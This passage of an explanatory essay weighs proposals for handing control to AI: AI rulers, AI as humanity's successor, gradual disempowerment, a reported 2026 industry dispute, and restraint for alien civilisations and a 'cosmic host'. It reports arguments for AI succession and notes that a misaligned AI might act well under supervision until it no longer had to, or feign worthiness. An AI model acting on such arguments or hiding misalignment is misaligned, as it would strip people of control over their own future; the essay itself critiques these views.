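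Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes a more recent version of the argument. Supporters of a handover argue that if AI became demonstrably better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be foolish and perhaps wrong to keep humans in charge. Likewise, they say, self-driving cars should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

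The comparison depends heavily on the word "demonstrably". Cars produce good statistics because they make billions of journeys and most crashes are small, but researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would still have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was as safe as American drivers. By the same statistical rule, showing that an AI ruler would cause a catastrophe less than once in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years of AI rule without a catastrophe. Letting AI run 300 towns for ten years would add up to the same 3,000 years, but it would test how the AI behaved with limited power under human supervision, and a misaligned system might behave well until it no longer had to.

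Even an excellent ruler might be worse than a mediocre government that people can dismiss. Suppose human governments are bad 30 per cent of the time, but voters always replace the bad ones eventually. An AI ruler starts out good but has a 1 per cent chance each decade of going permanently wrong. The AI is the better choice at first, but after about 350 years the chance that it has gone wrong passes 30 per cent and keeps rising towards certainty. Someone who takes the person-affecting view could reasonably prefer the AI, while someone who takes the impersonal view should not. Being able to dismiss the AI would change the result, but the AI would then be more like a civil servant than a ruler.

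A separate objection is lack of consent, because making good decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. A neighbour who manages money very well has no right to take over your bank account without your permission. People could consent to an AI ruler by voting for it, but their vote could legitimately bind those who voted against it or were not yet born only if later voters could reverse it.

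The philosopher John Stuart Mill objected even to a perfect despot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings such a regime would form. He thought people develop their minds partly by taking part in decisions that matter. His objection is strongest for politics and weakest for routine work, since few people feel diminished when a machine sorts their post.

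### AI as successor

Other writers would let AI inherit the future. *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes future machines as humanity's offspring. Moravec expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, after which the machines would seek their own fortunes and humanity would fade away. He regarded this much as parents regard children who outgrow them.

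Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for a handover of control to AI and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no unified government or agreed view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent agents will gain the most resources and power.

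The first reason fairly describes the obstacles to a halt, although the Montreal Protocol shows that countries can sometimes act together without a world government. The fourth is weaker because intelligence is only one source of power. More importantly, even if all four are true, they are only evidence about who will probably win, not about whether that would be good.

Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if humanity becomes able to design artificial creatures with better lives than any human, it should engineer its own extinction so that these creatures can use the planet's resources. He thinks this ability may come soon. His moral premise is that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a small sacrifice. The argument supports self-extinction as well as yielding control, and it depends on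 the impersonal view.

Shiller's argument also requires that the creatures can enjoy their lives, but nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. If the creatures' lives would be ten times as good as human lives, replacing humans gives a better outcome on average once the chance that they are conscious exceeds 10 per cent. Most people would want far better odds before replacing billions of people who are certainly conscious with machines that probably aren't. Bostrom has described the possible result of such a mistake as a "Disneyland without children", full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

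Someone can accept that the creatures have moral standing without accepting human extinction. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if the creatures could travel between stars, leaving Earth to humanity would deprive them of only a tiny fraction of what they could use. Replacing humanity makes sense only if the creatures have to share one planet with people and sharing it would make their lives much worse.

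The writer Daniel Faggella defends a more demanding version. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future of life. He also wants international cooperation to keep rivals from rushing out an unworthy one. His condition answers Sutton's critics, but someone still has to judge which successor is worthy, and a misaligned AI would have every reason to appear so. If the judges are wrong, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

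### Losing control without deciding to

People may also lose control without choosing any of these arrangements. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs writers and audiences. A ruler who mistreats everyone may face strikes or soldiers who refuse to fire on crowds.

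AI could remove institutions' need for people one step at a time. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then collects more of its revenue from companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to please voters. Companies can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI can write arguments to persuade the public. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people permanently unable to influence their own future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

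People could hand control to AI gradually, without any single step looking alarming. If each year AI takes over a tenth of the decisions people still make, then after twenty years people will make only 12 per cent of the decisions they make today. In the first year, a company can reverse the change by rehiring. By the twentieth, most people with the right skills have retired, and a company that returns to human staff loses to competitors that keep using AI. This is Collingridge's dilemma of control applied to human judgement, which becomes hard to restore.

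Countries with large oil revenues offer some indirect evidence. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and political scientists have found that such countries tend to be less democratic, but disagree about why. Norway, the exception usually cited, was already a stable democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, people should strengthen the institutions that give them influence before AI makes their labour unnecessary.

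Retired people are a partial counterexample to the theory. They do little paid work but remain powerful in most democracies because they vote and own property. Everyone might keep power in the same way after AI takes their jobs. But retired people also rely on working people who obey the law and would object if a government stopped counting retired people's votes. If machines did all the policing and administration, an election would matter only as long as the machines, or whoever controlled them, complied with the result.

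People might lose their understanding before they lose formal control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament that doesn't understand what it is approving can still legally refuse, but it has no good way of knowing when it should.

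People who believe that AI will inevitably take control have little reason to resist any particular step toward it, so the belief could help bring it about. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

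### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees thought humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. Mills also cited an old company slide that came to light in a lawsuit and described Anthropic's ideal future as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Her sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is.

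In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people based on what the systems thought made sense to reward, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

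Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei added that there might need to be limits on how autonomously AI is used to build the next AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

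The distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, and it answers the crudest version of the charge. It is much less clear in the cases Amodei himself raised. Deciding when to fire a weapon is a task, but it is also one of the gravest powers a state has, and distributing an economy's income is close to the whole of government. People could also lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe if they handed over enough separate tasks, without ever handing over governance. A better test is whether someone outside the system can understand a decision in time, stop it and reverse it. For example, a regulator can take a faulty car off the road, but no one can reverse a missile strike.

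Amodei's rivals opposed a handover more firmly in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, like Amodei, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The complaint is reasonable, because all these companies sell systems that take over more and more human work, but it also applies to Anthropic.

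Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, when they proposed evolving limits on AI and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is stronger than a slogan because they named something they would give up. But it would bind OpenAI only if someone else could decide when control was at risk, and with gradual disempowerment there might never be an obvious moment to make that decision.

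In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) says the argument between the companies misses the main issue, which he thinks is that all of them are racing to build machines that would make people obsolete, and that nobody voted for this or would if given the chance. His first claim is true. The polls only partly support the second, since they show that Americans want superintelligence to be safe before anyone builds it, and people who want that may still want it eventually.

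The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November, calling on nations to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants governments to agree on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

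Burnham's principle that people must always keep control would rule out an AI ruler, however wise, and Goertzel's Nanny. It would allow an international authority run by people. It doesn't settle which people should be in control, although he said that elected governments must shape AI's future. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. If nobody can show that people would keep control of those systems, the principle implies a halt on them until somebody can, which may be more than Burnham intended.

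## Restraint for the sake of other civilisations

If a misaligned superintelligence spread beyond Earth, it could destroy other civilisations or use up places where they would have lived. Nobody has found any sign of such civilisations, but the universe is so large that they may well exist. People deciding whether to risk creating such a superintelligence therefore also have to decide how much to count the losses of other civilisations.

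### Gambling or giving way

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, imagined that he was in charge of all humans and cared only about how the universe turned out. If an AI had an 80 per cent chance of producing a flourishing civilisation and a 20 per cent chance of turning everything within reach into something dull and worthless, he would shut humanity down rather than run the AI. He would do so because alien species face similar choices, and he wants to act as he hopes they will. His decision does not depend on thinking that failure would be several times as bad as success would be good.

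Steiner admits that he does care about himself, which makes him willing to accept much worse odds. He respects the argument for restraint, but his intuition is that other people wouldn't cooperate, let alone aliens.

A constructed example shows what his answer depends on. Call the part of the universe that humanity could settle its region, and give a flourishing region a value of 1. Success is worth 1. Failure leaves humanity's region worthless and also destroys k flourishing regions that belong to others. If humanity gives way, its region is worth v, which is 0 if nobody ever uses it and 1 if others use it as well as people would have. The gamble is worth

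0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × k

so giving way is better whenever v is above 0.8 − 0.2k. If failure would harm nobody else, others would have to make more than 80 per cent as much of the region as people would. If failure would destroy two other regions, 40 per cent is enough. If it would destroy more than four, humanity should give way even if its region then stays empty forever.

A slight preference for humanity's survival can reverse the answer. Suppose k is 1 and v is 0.7, so the gamble is worth 0.6 and an impartial judge would give way. If the judge adds a bonus s for humanity's survival, the gamble is worth 0.6 + 0.8s, because people survive only if the AI works. The gamble is then better than giving way if s is above 0.125, or an eighth of a region.

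But Steiner compares the gamble with self-extinction, whereas in a halt people go on living on Earth and leave the rest of their region to others. They keep the whole bonus, so the halt is worth v + s, and partiality is a reason for restraint. Even if v were only 0.5, anyone who valued humanity's survival at more than half a region should choose the halt over the gamble. The main exception is someone who hopes that superintelligence will greatly lengthen her own life, since she would die during a long halt anyway.

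### Cooperating without contact

The usual defence of acting as one hopes aliens will act, even if they will never know about it, starts from a prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself in another room. Any reasoning that leads one player to confess will lead the other to confess too, so each player's choice is excellent evidence of what the other will do, even though neither affects the other.

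In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld extended this reasoning to the whole universe, and others now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A large enough universe probably contains many beings who reason much like people, most of them too far away to contact. If a person gives some weight to what these beings value, that is evidence that they give some weight to what she values. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden explains that this matters mainly to people with "universe-wide values", who care about what happens even in places they can never reach.

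The argument can be tested on neighbouring civilisations that have never met but might eventually ruin one another. Suppose each can run an AI with a 20 per cent risk of failure, and its region would be ruined if its own AI or any of four neighbours' AIs failed. If they all go ahead, each region has a 33 per cent chance of surviving, because all five AIs must work. If life under a halt is worth half as much as success, they would all be better off if they all halted. Yet each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, since an 80 per cent chance of success is worth more than a halt worth half as much as success. They are in the same position as two rival laboratories, with no inspectors and no way to sign a treaty.

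Without a treaty, a civilisation could treat its own decision to halt as evidence that its neighbours will halt too, but that evidence would have to be strong. If the neighbours choose independently of one another, halting is the better choice only if it raises the civilisation's estimate of each neighbour's chance of halting from about 24 to 76 per cent. With twenty neighbours, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough.

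Many philosophers reject this approach because it treats evidence as influence. People carrying umbrellas are evidence of rain, but leaving an umbrella at home does not prevent rain. On this view, a civilisation should consider only what its choice will cause, and halting has no effect in a distant galaxy. This objection is harder to accept in the case of the exact copy, where a player who confesses can be almost certain that her copy has done the same.

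Aliens are unlikely to be close to exact copies of us, and even people who have read the same essays on this subject don't all act alike. Finnveden thinks a person's decision is at least 10 per cent as much evidence about what people with different values will do as about what people who share her values will do, but this is a guess and covers only humans. He would be surprised if the argument justified giving a random alien's values more than half the weight of one's own.

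Helping strangers is also hard without knowing what they want. Finnveden would leave most such decisions to later generations, who should know more about which values exist elsewhere. He warns against hurried commitments, and even against learning too much too early. Someone who relies on evidence in this way can influence only what she has not yet found out, so knowledge can weaken her bargaining power.

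Steiner's version has another problem if the argument works. In the discussion of *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, a reader points out that no civilisation can tell whether it is the first, and suggests that each should act as if it were. If every civilisation shuts itself down so that others can take over, nobody takes over, and v falls to zero. A more sensible rule for all civilisations would be to hold back while the risk is high and go ahead once it is low. A halt fits this rule much better than self-extinction, because a civilisation that has halted can still reduce its risk.

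### Would anyone else settle the region?

The value of humanity's restraint depends on whether another civilisation would use what humanity left. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, offers a way to estimate how likely that is. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding and visibly changes the places it takes. The paper's model has three parameters: how often grabby civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" lie between lifeless matter and a grabby civilisation. A hard step is one so unlikely that most planets never complete it.

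Hanson and colleagues want to explain why humans have appeared so early. If life needs n hard steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of completing them all within a time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to do so. Some stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future.

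Grabby civilisations would remove the puzzle by filling the universe. Newcomers could not arise in places already taken, so any civilisation that starts independently has to start early. Astronomers see no regions that aliens have visibly changed, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, must expand very fast. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, they arrive shortly after they first become visible.

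This explanation is ingenious, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that humans might not look early if planets around long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, which would leave much less reason to believe in grabby aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions a different assumption, that expansion would be visible. An empty sky suggests that loud civilisations are rare, but it doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Davies and Wagner have suggested searching spacecraft images of the Moon for alien artefacts, which would be one way to look for such machines.

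*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* relies on Hanson's model and Tristan Cook's 2022 extension of it to claim that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe if people don't. Finnveden estimates that others would eventually take about two-thirds of the space humanity could reach first, and that only humanity would ever reach the remaining third. Maxime Riché puts the aliens' share at 84 per cent or more in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. His figure depends heavily on evidential reasoning. Crowded universes would contain many more beings just like us than empty ones, so someone who counts the choices of all those beings should act mostly as if the universe were crowded.

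The table gives the highest risk of ruin at which going ahead is still better than giving way. It applies these estimates to the worked example, on the assumption that failure would ruin only humanity's own region.

| Share of the region that others would settle | Others use it as well as people would | Half as well | A tenth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 84% | 16% | 58% | 92% |

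At Steiner's 20 per cent risk, giving way is better only if other civilisations would settle 84 per cent of the region and use it almost as well as humans would. The quality of those civilisations matters far more than how much space they would take. Riché starts from the view that humans are probably typical, so other civilisations should be about as good. One objection is that people can try to improve humanity's future but cannot improve an alien one, so anyone who expects to succeed has more reason to favour the human future.

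If an engineered plague killed everyone, other civilisations could still settle our region of space later, but a misaligned AI would probably keep it for itself. One participant in the online discussion *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* uses Finnveden's work to estimate that preventing an AI takeover is about three times as valuable as preventing other kinds of extinction. The estimate assumes that aliens would use the space as well as people would and that the AI's use of it would be worth nothing. Another participant warns that some AI catastrophes might not leave behind an AI that expands into space. Even so, concern for other civilisations is a much stronger reason to halt AI than to give up nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war on Earth would hardly affect them.

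### Soares's objection to leaving the future to aliens

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that leaving the future to aliens would waste most of its value. He isn't attached to humanity as it is now, and hopes people will befriend aliens and build conscious digital minds. He estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away. If humanity died out, a vast sphere of stars might stay empty for a very long time, and some of their fuel would burn unused.

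He also guesses that a typical alien civilisation would use the stars it did reach to create something much better than an empty universe but far worse than what people could achieve with aligned superintelligence. He gives odds of two or three to one that few advanced alien species, rather than many, are conscious. As with AI successors, a technically brilliant civilisation might have no conscious members to benefit from its achievements. If he is right, v could easily be 0.05 or less, and at a 20 per cent risk humanity should give way only if failure would destroy nearly four other regions.

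Soares is equally opposed to giving up superintelligence forever. He guesses that people who did so would have a 50 per cent chance of eventually being overpowered by evolved aliens, a 30 per cent chance of being overpowered by misaligned AI that aliens had built, and a 20 per cent chance of keeping their region. He expects that people left alone would probably do fairly well, but he thinks their future would still be orders of magnitude worse than one with superintelligence.

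He calls these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and says that no quantitative model lies behind them. He hadn't read Hanson's paper when he wrote, although he had absorbed many of Hanson's ideas. The figures show what he believes, but they are very weak evidence about aliens.

Soares's estimate of distance also limits the argument. He expects that the older a civilisation is, the further away it will be, so aliens are unlikely to arrive within the next few thousand years. The danger from them is therefore little reason not to halt for a century, though it is a reason not to halt for hundreds of millions of years. Soares wants people to delay superintelligence until they know how to align it.

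Soares's ranking of human and alien futures raises a harder problem, because it uses human standards. Soares accepts this and argues that we have no others to use. He says that concern for aliens is itself a human value, and that caring about them doesn't require treating every possible future as equally good. But a typical alien could rank its own species first with the same confidence. If every species thought that others would use its region only a tenth as well, each would give way only when its risk of ruin exceeded 90 per cent. If they all took risks that high, anyone who favoured no species would see nearly every region ruined.

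### Deference to a cosmic host

Other civilisations may also be far more advanced than humanity. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that people may have reason to defer to them. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever being or group of beings has the preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that humans live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are so many ways one could.

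The host might have norms, as clubs and countries do. These could arise because its members developed similar values as they matured, or because they coordinate by predicting one another's choices. People could then have a selfish reason to respect the norms, since their behaviour might affect how the host treats them or their descendants.

Bostrom also gives moral reasons for restraint. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger should usually leave it open even if she is strong enough to shut it. A guest follows house rules that seem odd to him, and a new immigrant obeys laws she had no part in making. If there are moral facts, beings who know far more than people about everything else may also know more about morality.

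Bostrom thinks the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, so such humility doesn't necessarily call for a halt. People don't know the cosmic norms, and even if they did, they could do little about them beyond Earth. A superintelligence would be better at working them out and following them. One fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

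The host would therefore dislike delays that would likely prevent people from ever building superintelligence. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and competition eventually forces it to continue. In the other, governments ban advanced AI worldwide, and public hostility and new enforcement agencies make the ban harder to lift. He thinks the second pause is much more likely to become permanent.

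Bostrom allows that the host may prefer people to solve alignment before they build advanced AI. Human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A misaligned AI might want everything it could reach, which would make it a bad neighbour. But he adds that if failed alignment usually gives AIs the same goal, a host made up of such AIs might welcome another. The paper is a draft, and he says it doesn't cover every relevant consideration.

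Unlike humanity, a guest can ask about the house rules, which weakens the comparison between them. Bostrom suggests that people imagine how a dispute would look to an outsider and keep their options open until they know more. This advice is reasonable, but it supports a reversible halt at least as well as it supports building a superintelligence.

A March 2026 critique, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, describes the argument as a ladder in which each rung depends on the ones below. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, coordinate over enormous distances, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Those preferences must give people a reason to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five rungs had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones below it, the argument would have a 17 per cent chance of holding.

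Astronomers and philosophers have imagined many advanced civilisations that would take no interest in anyone else. Some might hide because they feared attack, or stay dormant for billions of years until the universe had cooled enough for them to compute more efficiently. Others might believe in leaving strangers alone. If humanity did meet a stronger civilisation, it might impose its wishes on us. People would then have a prudent reason to obey, but no more moral reason than they have to obey a robber.

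*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, by the critique's author, describes tests of how language models handle these ideas. The models were given written principles that assumed either a low or a high chance that a cosmic host exists, then asked about moral dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly kept favouring human welfare whichever principles it received, while Gemini 3 Pro was much easier to steer towards the host. The author warns that the samples were small and that the models may have been matching patterns instead of reasoning. The tests can't show what aliens want, though they may reveal something about how companies train their models.

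People would need some idea of what a powerful host wanted before a 17 per cent chance that one exists could guide their choice. If it is as likely to prefer a halt as a launch, the chance that it exists gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

### If aliens strike to limit the damage

A stronger civilisation might use force rather than wait for humanity to defer to it. Suppose aliens destroy two cities where people are building a dangerous AI, killing 20 million people, and explain that the AI had a 20 per cent chance of wiping out a neighbouring civilisation of 100 billion. On average, the attack would save 20 billion lives, a thousand times as many as it ended.

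Those figures would make the attack seem justified even if the explanation had only slightly more than a one in 1,000 chance of being true. But any conqueror could invent such figures, so humanity would need evidence that its own scientists could check. It would also want to know why the aliens had not sent a warning first or destroyed only the machines.

If the evidence was good, it would be wrong to restart the project or to guard it against further attack. The aliens would not need authority over humanity to object, since people who are about to be killed may defend themselves, and others may defend them. By the same reasoning, the aliens' right to use force would end when the danger did. Humanity would be entitled to resist any further strike once it had shut the project down and let the aliens confirm this.

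The residents of the two cities are in a different position, because most of them had nothing to do with the AI. Philosophers of war discuss a similar case, in which a pilot is justified in bombing an arms factory although the explosion will kill innocent people next door. They disagree about whether the neighbours may shoot the pilot down to save themselves. Many people would find it hard to blame the neighbours for trying, even if they hoped the pilot would succeed.

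Retaliation is much harder to defend than resistance. Destroying an alien city would not bring anyone back, and it would punish aliens who had no part in the decision to attack. Retaliation could be justified only if it was likely to prevent another unjustified attack. Human governments would probably feel strong pressure to retaliate anyway, which is one more reason for humanity to deal with any danger it poses to other civilisations before they have to.

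In a more extreme version, the aliens say that humanity itself is the danger and that the only solution is to exterminate it. This is very hard to believe, because a civilisation that could exterminate humanity could almost certainly confine it to the solar system or take away its dangerous machines. Anyone who accepted the claim would also be much more likely to be deluded than correct. Humanity would be right to resist extermination while offering to accept limits on what it builds.

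### Whether human extinction would be bad

Whether humanity should give way completely also depends on what would be bad about its extinction. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. Torres sorts views about the other aspects of extinction into three groups.

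On an equivalence view, which Torres holds, how bad extinction is depends only on how it happens. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible because it would have the most victims, and the absence of people afterwards would not make it worse. Like the person-affecting view, equivalence views therefore permit but don't require self-extinction if it is painless and everyone agrees, though agreement among eight billion people is almost impossible.

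Further-loss views, such as the impersonal view, count being extinct as an additional loss. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only killing everyone ends humanity's future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On these views, self-extinction can be terrible even if everyone consents.

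Other civilisations change how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should mind human extinction less if aliens would later fill the same space with happy lives. Someone who thinks humans matter because they are the universe's only moral agents would have to abandon that argument if they learned that aliens were moral agents too. But aliens could not easily make up for the loss if what matters is that humans finish their own projects, such as a complete scientific account of the universe.

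Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better to be extinct than to continue existing. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of this position, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children, and rejects killing anyone to achieve it. Most other pro-extinctionists also oppose violence, though Torres notes that a few groups support killing everyone for the sake of the environment.

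Steiner's reason for giving way depends on alien lives being worth living, so Benatar's argument can't support it. If existence harms every creature that can suffer, a galaxy full of aliens is no better than a galaxy full of people, and leaving aliens room to grow would only add to the harm.

All three groups can agree that it would be wrong to launch a machine likely to kill aliens who already exist, since nearly everyone in them objects to killing. They disagree about leaving room for aliens who might exist later. An equivalence theorist who counts only harms to actual beings sees no loss if those aliens never exist, while a further-loss theorist may see an enormous one.
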